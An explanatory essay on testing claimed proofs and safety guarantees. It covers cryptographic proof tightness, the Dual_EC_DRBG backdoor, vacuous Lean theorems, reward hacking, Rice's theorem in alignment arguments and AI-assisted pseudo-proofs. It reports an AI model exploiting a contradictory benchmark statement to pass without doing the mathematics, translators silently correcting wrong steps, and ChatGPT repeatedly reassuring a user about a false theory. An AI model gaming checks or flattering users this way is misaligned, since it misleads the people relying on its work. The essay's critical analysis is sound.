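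In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes complained, among other things, that cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure" without putting the lost factor into the calculation. With that factor included, the theorem may guarantee very little at the key sizes people use. Longer keys would make up for the loss but slow the scheme down, and designers often choose the key length as if the factor were 1.

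Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied angrily in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defending rigorous proof and accusing Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding the research. A more technical answer is that the factor limits what the proof can show, but a loose proof doesn't mean that anybody knows an attack. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for Full Domain Hash, in which the loss depends on how many signatures the attacker sees rather than how many hashes are calculated. With 2^30 signatures, the limit improves from 2^−20 to about 2^−50, though the scheme is the same.

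Even the loose proof has some value. An attack that worked half the time would solve the RSA problem with probability 2^−61, far more than the 2^−80 that experts consider possible. The proof therefore rules out attacks that usually succeed, but not one that succeeds once in two million attempts.

Koblitz and Menezes were right about the arithmetic, and their criticism is easy to meet. Cryptographers can state L for realistic numbers of users, messages and calculations, and choose the key length accordingly. Elliptic-curve schemes need roughly two extra bits of key for each extra bit of security, so making up for a loss of 2^60 adds about 120 bits. A reviewer who finds only "negligible" or "polynomial" in a security theorem should ask for the actual numbers.

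### Two sets of constants from the NSA

Sometimes nobody outside the organisation that supplied a constant knows where it came from. Two famous examples came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and they turned out very differently.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST standardised in the 2000s. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. One can add points on such a curve, and so multiply a point by a whole number, but with large numbers nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. The generator keeps a secret number s and works as follows:

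1. It calculates the point s · Q and outputs most of the digits of its first coordinate.
2. It calculates the point s · P, and the first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = e · Q. This person can recover s · Q from one output by trying all values of the 16 missing bits, of which there are only 65,536. Multiplying by e gives e · s · Q = s · P, which reveals the next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys, while the output looks random to everyone else.

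Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew e, and innocent explanations seemed possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quotes, was puzzled: "It makes no sense as a trap door: It's public, and rather obvious." In 2013 the New York Times reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

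The designers could have prevented the suspicion by calculating Q from a public text with a hash function, because nobody can choose e first and then find a text that produces the matching point.

The other example concerns the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) notes that these constants are different from those of Dual_EC_DRBG. A hash function turns a 160-bit "seed" into one of each curve's coefficients, so nobody can choose that coefficient directly. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried many of them until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about.

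Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story people had until then. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, reportedly hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. He died in 2023, and nobody ever found a sentence that worked.

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers and their model Claude found the real origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. Valsorda (2026) confirmed it with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started with the current time in seconds. The original program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tested whether they gave a suitable curve. For the curve P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program used the 1,842nd candidate.

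The procedure produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. For P-256, the program had already found a suitable seed on its 876th attempt. A suspicious reader might think the NSA picked the seeds it liked.

Valsorda addresses this by calculating how many choices the agency could have had. If it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 (about 63 million possibilities) and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had about a billion choices, or 2^30. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described an attack that would have needed about 2^70 choices. If a secret weakness affected one curve in 2^70, an agency with 2^30 choices would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a weak curve. The calculation doesn't rule out a more common weakness that affects, say, one curve in a million. But Valsorda cites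 an argument by Koblitz and Menezes that researchers were unlikely to have missed such a weakness for so long, and they have now been looking for more than 25 years.

The seeds had not been rigged, even though they had all the marks of a suspicious constant, including a supplier with a bad record and a story that turned out to be wrong. An unexplained constant is therefore only a reason to investigate. A reviewer can begin with Valsorda's calculation, estimating how many values the supplier could have chosen from and how rare a weakness the supplier could have found among them. In Dual_EC_DRBG, the supplier could pick e first and calculate the points from it, so a single choice was enough.

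## Ask whether the definitions can fail

A theorem about safety depends on what its authors mean by "safe", so a reviewer has to examine the defined words as well as the numbers. Critics sometimes call a definition unfalsifiable. Strictly speaking, no definition can be false, because a definition predicts nothing. If a company defines a safe infusion pump as one that never delivers more than 5 ml of a drug in any hour, it has only announced how it will use a word. But the company also makes two claims that can be false:

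- Its pump meets the definition.
- A pump that meets the definition will not give patients a harmful dose.

A definition deserves the label "unfalsifiable" if no observation could count against the first claim, or if the makers treat the second as true by definition. Three tests help to find out:

1. **Name a system that fails the definition.** A pump whose valve can stick open fails.
2. **Name a system that passes.** A pump with an outlet too narrow to let 5 ml through in an hour passes.
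3. **Name an observation that would tell them apart.** Anyone can run both pumps into a measuring cylinder.

The company could instead define a safe pump as one that "operates at an acceptable level of risk" and decide afterwards what is acceptable. The pump with the sticking valve would then fail only if the company decided it did, and nobody else could settle the question by measuring.

A definition can pass all three tests and still be a weak specification of the kind discussed earlier. For example, a pump that never delivers anything meets the 5 ml definition.

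### Definitions that everything meets

Mathematical notation can hide the fact that a definition excludes nothing. Suppose a company says that its delivery robot "provably optimises a reward function". In reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a reward function gives each action a number. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

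J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

If the reward is always 1, the sum is 1 / (1 − γ) whatever the robot does, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Every policy is therefore optimal, whether the robot delivers parcels or drives into a canal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward function "trivial" if it gives all the policies under consideration the same value.

Banning trivial rewards doesn't fix the claim, because a reward function can still give 1 whenever a robot does what the canal robot's policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The canal robot then scores 10, the maximum, while a robot that delivers parcels scores less. The company's claim rules something out only if the company names the reward function in advance. For example, the canal robot would fail the claim "It maximises the number of undamaged parcels delivered per day".

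The same point comes up in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so fitting a utility function to a system doesn't show that it has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. Both that article and a LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, dispute how much follows from the argument for real agents, but the post accepts that the argument is technically sound, which is all a reviewer needs.

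In a formal statement, swapping two words can have the same effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. A continuous function f on a non-empty closed and bounded set has a largest value:

- There is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x).

An AI translator might write this instead:

- For every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The second statement is true of every function, because we can always choose x = y. For example, f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it still satisfies the second statement. Lean accepts both versions and a prover can prove both, so a successful proof doesn't show which one the translator wrote. Looking for a function that fails the second statement quickly reveals the mistake, because no such function exists.

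### Safe because the process approved it

A company may also define a safe product as one that has passed its safety review. "All our released products are safe" is then true as long as the company follows its own procedure, even if the reviewers approve everything.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of such a definition. It assumes a "judge", a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge accepts all its outputs. The paper then adds a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless dummy output that the judge accepts. A one-line proof shows that the filtered system is aligned.

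Melo and colleagues' definition of alignment can fail, because they require the judge to reject at least one output, and an unfiltered system that produces that output is not aligned. The claim to test is that any output the judge approves is harmless. If the judge rejects only answers that contain the word "explosive", it approves bomb-making instructions that avoid the word, and the theorem is still true. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

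A reviewer can ask the makers to describe an output that they would say the judge had wrongly approved. If they can't, because they define "aligned" as "approved", they should say "approved" instead. The reviewer can also ask for the criteria as they stood before the review. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a safety criterion that changed to match whatever the system did "would certify everything vacuously".

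A process's approval can still be strong evidence of safety if approved products have far fewer accidents than rejected or unreviewed ones. But whoever counts the accidents has to decide what an accident is without using the process's own verdict.

### Conditions that nothing meets

A *vacuous truth* is a statement that is true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every phone in this drawer is charged" is false only if the drawer contains a phone that isn't charged. If the drawer is empty, the statement is true, and so is "every phone in this drawer is broken".

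Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a case where this made a wrong calculation provable. The original step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, which is right because 3^(x+2) = 9 · 3^x. An automatic rule changed the 45 to 51. Kimina, an AI model specialised in translating mathematics into Lean, turned the altered step into this theorem, which Tolmach and Klaus print as:

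`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

The symbol ℕ means that x is a whole number, 0 or larger. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no such x satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem is therefore true whatever its conclusion, even 0 = 1. In the correct version of the step, Kimina had made x a real number, which gives the solution x ≈ 1.465.

Cornish and colleagues wanted to know how often AI translators turn wrong reasoning into true theorems. They took 12,784 steps from 1,179 mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 made a subtly wrong version of each step. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each translation and its negation. The results have the following meanings:

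| Step | Translation proved | Translation refuted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | As it should be | The translator introduced an error |
| Altered to be wrong | The translator silently corrected the step | As it should be |

All four specialised translators often corrected wrong steps silently. Of the four, Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it silently corrected wrong ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues think a likely cause is that developers train the specialised models to produce provable statements. The general-purpose models are also far larger, so the comparison can't confirm this.

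Nearly all the altered steps were wrong, as intended. Three AI judges accepted 97.8% of the alterations, and human annotators agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9% of the 219 items they examined. Rerunning the benchmark with simple rule-based alterations did not change the ranking of the specialised translators. But the benchmark measures more than vacuous truth, because a translator that changes 51 back to 45 also counts as correcting the step, even though its theorem is true for an ordinary reason. The benchmark also misses some bad translations. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

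Impossible conditions also appear in longer formal statements, where they are harder to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem in CombiBench, a collection of mathematical problems in Lean. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with some minimal period. The Lean version required that no smaller number, including 0, be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so every sequence has period 0 and none meets the condition. An AI model used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem without doing any of the mathematics. Lean correctly accepted the proof, and the maintainers have since corrected the statement.

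*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) presents an automatic check for such cases, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict one another. The idea came from a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. An AI judge had compared a plain-language version of the formal statement with the original and found it faithful, but two conditions in the formal statement contradicted each other. The check can miss a contradiction if the proof uses the form of the conclusion.

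The surest check is to ask the makers for one example that satisfies all the theorem's conditions at once. If they can produce one, ideally with a machine-checked proof that it qualifies, the theorem isn't vacuous.

### Assertions that the program never reaches

Vacuous proofs also occur in industrial software. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-examining Amazon's proofs about aws-c-common, a C library that many of Amazon's other libraries depend on. Amazon had written 169 "unit proofs", short C programs that each set up inputs, call one function and assert what should be true of the result. The verification tool CBMC searches for any run, up to a certain size, that violates an assertion.

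If no run reaches an assertion, no run can violate it, and the tool reports success. Priya and colleagues therefore used their own tool, SeaHorn, to check whether each assertion was reachable. In the proof for a function that swaps two elements of a queue, some assertions were not. In simplified form, the proof checked them only under this condition:

`if (a < (b - 5) && a >= (b + 5))`

No number is both smaller than b − 5 and at least b + 5. The programmer had written "and" (`&&`) instead of "or". The mistake had been there for at least two years, although CBMC's coverage report showed that the proof never ran that part of the code. Such reports are easy to ignore because programs often contain unreachable lines for legitimate reasons.

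The reachability check also led indirectly to a more important fault. At first Priya and colleagues assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed, and the tool warned that some assertions had become vacuous. When they allowed requests to fail, one of the proofs failed. The cause was Amazon's definition of a valid byte buffer, a block of memory with a capacity and a length in use. The definition compared the available memory with the length instead of the capacity, so a buffer with a stated capacity of 16 bytes, a length of 0 and no memory counted as valid. Amazon then reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many problems.

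Another unit proof, once repaired, used a definition that can't fail. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. In the error case, the original proof asserted that the *sum* of the two numbers would be too large. This is wrong for 2^40 and 2^40, whose product overflows while their sum doesn't. Nobody noticed because, to save time, the proof tried only 0 and the largest 64-bit number as the first factor, and the assertion is true for both. Amazon repaired the proof by asserting that CBMC's built-in overflow test reports an overflow. But when Amazon compiles the library for CBMC, a call to the same built-in replaces the multiplication function. The repaired proof therefore compares the built-in with itself and, as Priya and colleagues note, checks none of the code the library really runs.

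Priya and colleagues report no new bugs in the library, though the faults they list include a helper function that breaks a rule of the C language and is also called by production code. Their check can miss an unreachable assertion if the compiler deletes it before the tool analyzes the code, and the warnings about deleted code were too numerous to be useful.

### Definitions that no capable system could meet

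A definition can also be so strict that the only thing left to prove is that nothing meets it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI** (artificial general intelligence): whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

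The simplest version of their argument concerns a system A that predicts whether programs always stop. It goes as follows:

1. Write a program G that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once.
2. If A answered that G always stops, the answer would be false. A is safe, so it never gives this answer.
3. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning, and so has a proof that G stops.
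4. A can't give the answer that people can prove, so A is not an AGI.

The argument is valid and closely related to Gödel's and Turing's proofs. The definition of "safe" also passes the three tests. A system that always answers "don't know" is safe, a system that has once made a false claim is not, and the false claim distinguishes them. But the definition is much less convincing as an account of safety. A system can truthfully tell a murderer which dose of a drug is lethal and still count as safe, but not if it makes a single misprint in a billion answers. The definition of AGI is just as strict, since one missed problem disqualifies a system.

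The argument also works on people. Imagine an expert, Carla, who never makes a mistake about programs. Now imagine a program that runs forever if Carla says it stops, and otherwise stops at once. Carla's colleagues can prove that it stops, but she can't say so without being wrong. We wouldn't conclude that Carla lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that humans are superior to AI.

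Panigrahy and Sharan also state in the abstract that their definitions are strict and that practical systems may rely on others. The result still holds under slightly looser definitions. In one variant, the system may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, but it still has to abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99. In another, the problem is finite, but the system needs almost as many steps as the size of the problem, while people have a short proof. Every version relies on a problem built around the AI system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for claiming that safe and useful AI is impossible.

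*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* contains a similar case. The paper calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy improves the result on one while worsening it on the other. When all policies are allowed, two non-trivial reward functions meet this condition only if they rank every policy in the same order. The paper calls the definition "arguably too strict", since a reward for washing dishes would fail it if a robot could, in principle, solve climate change while washing them badly. The paper also says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, yet concludes that developers can't safely optimise learned rewards because these are almost certainly hackable. That conclusion needs evidence about which policies training produces, which the definition doesn't supply.

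### What Rice's theorem rules out

Many arguments that nobody can prove AI safe rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose an algorithm could decide a property P. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works with "not P"), and let Q be a program that has P. Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w and then runs Q. If M stops on w, the new program behaves like Q and so has P. If M runs forever, the new program never returns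 anything and so lacks P. We could therefore use the algorithm for P to decide whether any M stops on any w, which contradicts Turing's result.

Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI and concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A reader may take this to mean that nobody can prove any such system safe, but these are different claims:

- For every method, there is some program that the method can't handle.
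- There is no program that anyone can prove safe.

Rice's theorem supports only the first. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it always stops, but the proof of binary search shows that binary search always stops. The theorem also doesn't rule out a method that may answer "don't know". Such a method is incomplete, but what it certifies can still be correct. Proof checkers work this way in practice, rejecting some correct programs because nobody has found a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide the safety of any one fixed, finite system, though it may be far too slow to run.

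The paper also considers systems that rewrite their own software, and concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose the infusion pump's controller rewrites itself every night, but a separate, fixed program cuts any requested rate above 5 ml an hour down to 5. The controller's behaviour may never stop changing, but the limit holds as long as the controller can't alter the fixed program. The theorem doesn't cover this design, because the theorem assumes a form of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this when discussing protective monitors, and adds that such restrictions sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, but the abstract doesn't mention this assumption.

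Another of the paper's theorems is that, for any verifier that tests a system on only finitely many inputs, some system will pass and still misbehave on other inputs. This is a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to a proof based on the program's code.

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but draw the opposite practical conclusion. They argue that developers should combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, rather than build an arbitrary AI system and then look for a proof. Developers can build an unlimited number of systems with proofs this way. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop, for example by limiting its number of steps.

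Melo and colleagues overstate what this last requirement does when they write that it makes other properties decidable. It does so if inputs have a fixed length, because one can in principle test them all, although there are already about 10^30 inputs of 100 bits. But some properties remain undecidable when inputs can be any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program for n steps and print "alarm" if that other program has stopped. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it ever prints "alarm" amounts to deciding whether the other program stops.

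Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on all possible finite hardware configurations. That is true of arbitrary properties, but a manufacturer needs a proof only for its own design and the machines it will run on. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out designing a system so that its safety can be proved. This doesn't show that anyone can build a capable AI system this way or state a property worth proving about it, and proposals for provably safe AI depend on both.

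## Translate invented terms into standard ones

Suppose a vendor sells a search program with the theorem "Every halving-stable search is index-coherent". Neither term is standard, so nobody can tell from the sentence how much the vendor has proved. In the *substitution test*, a reviewer replaces each invented term with its definition, does the same for any invented terms in the definitions, and continues until only standard language remains. Depending on the definitions, the vendor's sentence could turn into very different claims:

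| Meaning of "halving-stable" | Meaning of "index-coherent" | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a binary search of a sorted array | Finds the key or reports that it is absent | A known result under a new name |
| Never drops the half that holds the key | Finds the key or reports that it is absent | An assumption under a technical name |
| Stays index-coherent at every step | Is halving-stable | A circle |
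| Is a binary search that, before giving up, checks two elements on either side of where it stopped | Finds the key even if somebody has swapped two neighbours in a sorted array | Possibly something new |

The first theorem can still be useful to a customer if the vendor has also proved that its program is a binary search. With the second set of definitions, the vendor still has to do the main job, which is to show that its program never drops the wrong half. With the circular definitions, there is no theorem. The claim about swapped neighbours is true, and the usual proof doesn't cover it because the array is no longer sorted. But the test can't show that a result is new, so the reviewer still has to search the literature.

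If a term has no definition, the substitution breaks off, and there is no theorem to review until the makers define it.

*The Master Equation*, a preprint on Zenodo, offers proofs of several famous conjectures from one formula, P(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T). The standard name for this formula is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists have used since the nineteenth century. It gives the probability P of a state x with energy E at temperature T. By itself, the formula excludes almost nothing, because any distribution of positive probabilities can be written this way by setting E(x) = −T · ln P(x). Any proof would therefore have to depend on the specific choice of E. One of the preprint's results is that fluid flows always stay smooth, which OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof contradicts.

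### Six Millennium problems for $59,904

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. Six were still open on 30 August 2026, when a company called AIX Global Innovations published a 54-page paper claiming to have solved them all. Its founders, Denise Holt and Denis Ovseyenko, reported using rented IBM quantum computers for 10 hours and 24 minutes, including 18 minutes on the Riemann hypothesis, at a total cost of $59,904.

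Two days later AIX released Lean code that it said would let anyone verify the results. Marin Ivezic, a consultant on quantum technology, examined the code in *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the source of the findings below. He had already attacked an earlier AIX claim, so he was not neutral, but much of his evidence is the output of an audit script that AIX supplied with the code.

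AIX bases its argument on "committed spectral certificates", which it attributes to a proprietary "governed spectral oracle". According to Ivezic, these certificates are unproved premises in the Lean code. Lean checks only that the conclusions follow from them.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good place to apply the test. It states that every nontrivial zero of a certain function, the zeta function, has real part 1/2. AIX's theorem has a premise named `corr`, which matches every such zero to a point in the spectrum of an operator. The theorem's name indicates that the operator is self-adjoint, a standard term for the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a symmetric matrix. In ordinary language, the theorem is roughly this:

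*If every nontrivial zero has the form 1/2 + iλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of a self-adjoint operator, then every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2.*

This is true. An operator A is self-adjoint if ⟨Av, w⟩ = ⟨v, Aw⟩ for all v and w. If Av = λv for some nonzero v, then setting w = v shows that λ equals its own complex conjugate, so λ is real. The real part of 1/2 + iλ is therefore 1/2. Mathematicians usually credit this approach to David Hilbert and George Pólya. The hard part is finding an operator that matches the zeros, which AIX's theorem assumes has already been done.

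Logan (2025) offered the Lean community a project with a similar plan built around a "Zeta Resonator". The resonator is also a self-adjoint operator whose spectrum is supposed to match the zeros, so a reviewer should first check whether the code proves the match or assumes it. Logan said he was "not claiming anything final" and invited people to break the argument, which is a much better way to present such work.

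The other AIX results have similar gaps:

| Problem | AIX's own audit | What the Lean code contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang–Mills | Conditional | A conclusion that depends on two unproved premises |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | Conditional | A conclusion whose central equality, for every elliptic curve, is a premise |
| P versus NP | Conditional | A conclusion with three premises, one of them about every fast algorithm |
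| Navier–Stokes | Closed | A definition of the statement, with no proof |
| Hodge | Closed | A proof that combining the lists [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1] gives [1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1] |

The Hodge result is school algebra, since its lists are just the coefficients in (1 + x + x² + x³)(1 + x + x²) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 3x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵. These numbers describe one geometric space, whereas the Hodge conjecture is about every space in a very large class.

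Ivezic also found three theorems with identical statements, named after Navier–Stokes, Hodge, and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. Each assumes that a property called `declInv` passes from every number n to n + 1, and concludes that every n has the property. This is ordinary mathematical induction. Because `declInv` means the same thing in all three theorems, they can't be about fluids, geometry and number theory respectively.

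AIX pointed out that Lean's report on its theorems listed no unproved axioms of the company's own. Ivezic accepts this, but the report doesn't list a theorem's premises. "If P, then P" gets a clean report even when P is false. At least one of AIX's premises may well be false. Ivezic describes the Navier–Stokes claim as covering every smooth starting condition for all future time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that, nine days after AIX's paper, OpenAI announced a flow that breaks down. If AIX's conclusion is that flows stay smooth, at least one of its premises must be false, even if Lean checked the proof correctly.

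In another case that Ivezic describes, replacing one term with its definition was enough to expose the problem. In June 2026 somebody advertised a Lean proof that P = NP. Within a day, a reader pointed out that the first version of the project had defined its main proposition as `True`, which Lean can prove without any mathematics. The developers later replaced the definition with an axiom that had no connection to P or NP.

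People who believe they have solved a Millennium problem can avoid these doubts by proving a statement that someone else wrote. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of such statements, specifying the propositions that would count as solutions. The Riemann hypothesis now has a Lean proof, which Alpöge developed with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. According to MathWorld, the Lean and Mathlib communities independently verified it the next day.

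### What "d = 1" means

The Millennium paper builds on AIX's earlier claim that it had made IBM's ordinary quantum computers fault-tolerant (able to compute reliably despite constant hardware errors). In *FTQC Arrived Early*, Holt (2026) explains the method with terms such as "d=1 inversion", "governed execution" and "admissibility".

The letter d is the standard symbol for the distance of an error-correcting code. A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information, and the code stores one logical qubit in several physical ones so that the computer can detect and correct errors. A code of distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. For d = 1, both numbers are zero. AIX's register of 150 logical qubits is therefore 150 physical qubits without error correction. Holt reports "zero detected logical errors", but a code of distance 1 can't detect any.

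Holt attributes the reliability to "governance" by AIX's software, Seed IQ, which "steers" the processor into an "admissible" state. The whole claim depends on "governance", but readers can't translate that word into a standard term because, as she also writes, the methods are proprietary.

Holt's strongest evidence is that chips with different noise gave the same molecular energies to twelve decimal places. She says the method is designed to take noisy measurements from different chips to the same "fixed point". In standard terms, the processing after the measurement removes the differences between the chips. Ivezic attributes the agreement to a classical calculation based on Newton's method, which easily produces such agreement. If we use Newton's method to find the square root of 2, starting once from 1 and once from 3, the two answers agree to twelve decimal places after five steps. Holt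 replies to this kind of objection that AIX computes each energy from that chip's own measurements. But a calculation can use the measurements and still give nearly the same answer for very different ones. A better test would be to feed the software random data and see whether the answer changes.

### Theories written with chatbots

Some people now develop theories in conversation with a chatbot. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. The New York Times reported that he then spent about 300 hours over three weeks developing "chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics that ChatGPT told him could break encryption. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the theory after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

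*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, describes a growing number of people who believe they have made a breakthrough with an LLM's help, and estimates that false breakthroughs far outnumber real ones. It advises people to run sanity checks even if they feel confident.

Published examples often combine equations with invented terms. *The Omniproof*, a document on the website of the chatbot Claude, carries a notice that its content is user-generated and unverified. It claims to solve all seven Clay problems with a "Prime Imperative Law" about a lattice in a "Z-Field manifold". It also claims to correct Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for which Clay awarded the prize in 2010. According to the document, Perelman wrongly assumed a "closed system" that exchanges nothing with the universe around it.

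Looking up "closed" helps here, because the objection seems to confuse two meanings of the word. The Poincaré conjecture is about three-dimensional spaces that are closed in the topological sense, meaning finite in extent and without an edge. A closed system in physics is something different.

*A Unified Toggle-Based Solution to the Clay Millennium Prize Problems* uses a "Universal Binary Principle" and expresses it in a special language, UBP-Lang. The language had no working interpreter, so the paper used Python simulations instead to show the proof "conceptually". Most of these problems are about infinitely many cases, and a simulation covers only a limited number. Nobody can say what a UBP-Lang script means until someone writes the interpreter, or at least exact rules for one.

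Forums and researchers have responded partly by limiting what they read. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to submit AI-generated text. The physics blog 4gravitons answered readers who had sent in AI-assisted discoveries with a post titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong". These responses are sensible ways to save time, because so many such theories fail, but they are poor guides to whether an individual claim is correct.

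Brooks's experience suggests that an author can easily check a theory's content by starting a new conversation with a different model, presenting the theory as somebody else's, and asking the model to define every coined term in standard language and identify the first step that doesn't follow. The answer may be wrong, so the author should look up the definitions too. If neither the author nor the model can supply a definition, a mathematician has nothing to review yet.

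### Mathiness before chatbots

Researchers with strong credentials have faced similar complaints. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer coined "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols but connects them only loosely. One of his examples was a growth model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that includes "location" as an input to production. Romer objected that the mathematics gave this word no meaning. He contrasted it with "capital" in Robert Solow's 1956 model, a term readers can connect to machines and buildings.

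Romer's claim that academic politics causes mathiness is hard to test, but there is some evidence that decorative mathematics impresses readers. In a 2012 experiment, Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two research papers, one with an irrelevant sentence containing an equation. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, while those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

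In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest more than their definitions support, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for parts of a training method. The "fear" example came from one of Lipton's own papers.

Their example of unnecessary mathematics was the original paper on Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem that Adam finds the best solution for convex problems, which are bowl-shaped, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed that the theorem was also false. They used a loss that is C·x in every third round and −x in the other two, for x between −1 and 1 and C above 2. The total over three rounds is (C − 2)·x, so the best choice is x = −1. With certain settings, Adam goes to x = +1, the worst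 choice. Adam remained extremely popular because people used it for its results rather than its theorem.

Research has since undermined another explanation that Lipton and Steinhardt questioned. The inventors of batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up the training of neural networks, had credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding random noise after the normalisation, which made the inputs shift more. The networks still trained faster than networks without batch normalisation. The researchers also measured the shift more directly and found that batch normalisation often didn't reduce it. The invented term became useful once it was precise enough to test, but the technique worked for some other reason.

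### Coined terms that proved sound

When Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the term "zero-knowledge proof" in 1985, they defined it exactly. The term must have sounded like a contradiction, but a reader can try out the definition on a simple example.

Let n be the product of two large primes that nobody else knows, and let y be the remainder of x² after division by n. Peggy knows x and wants to convince Victor of this without revealing it. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by n:

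1. Peggy picks a random number r and sends a = r².
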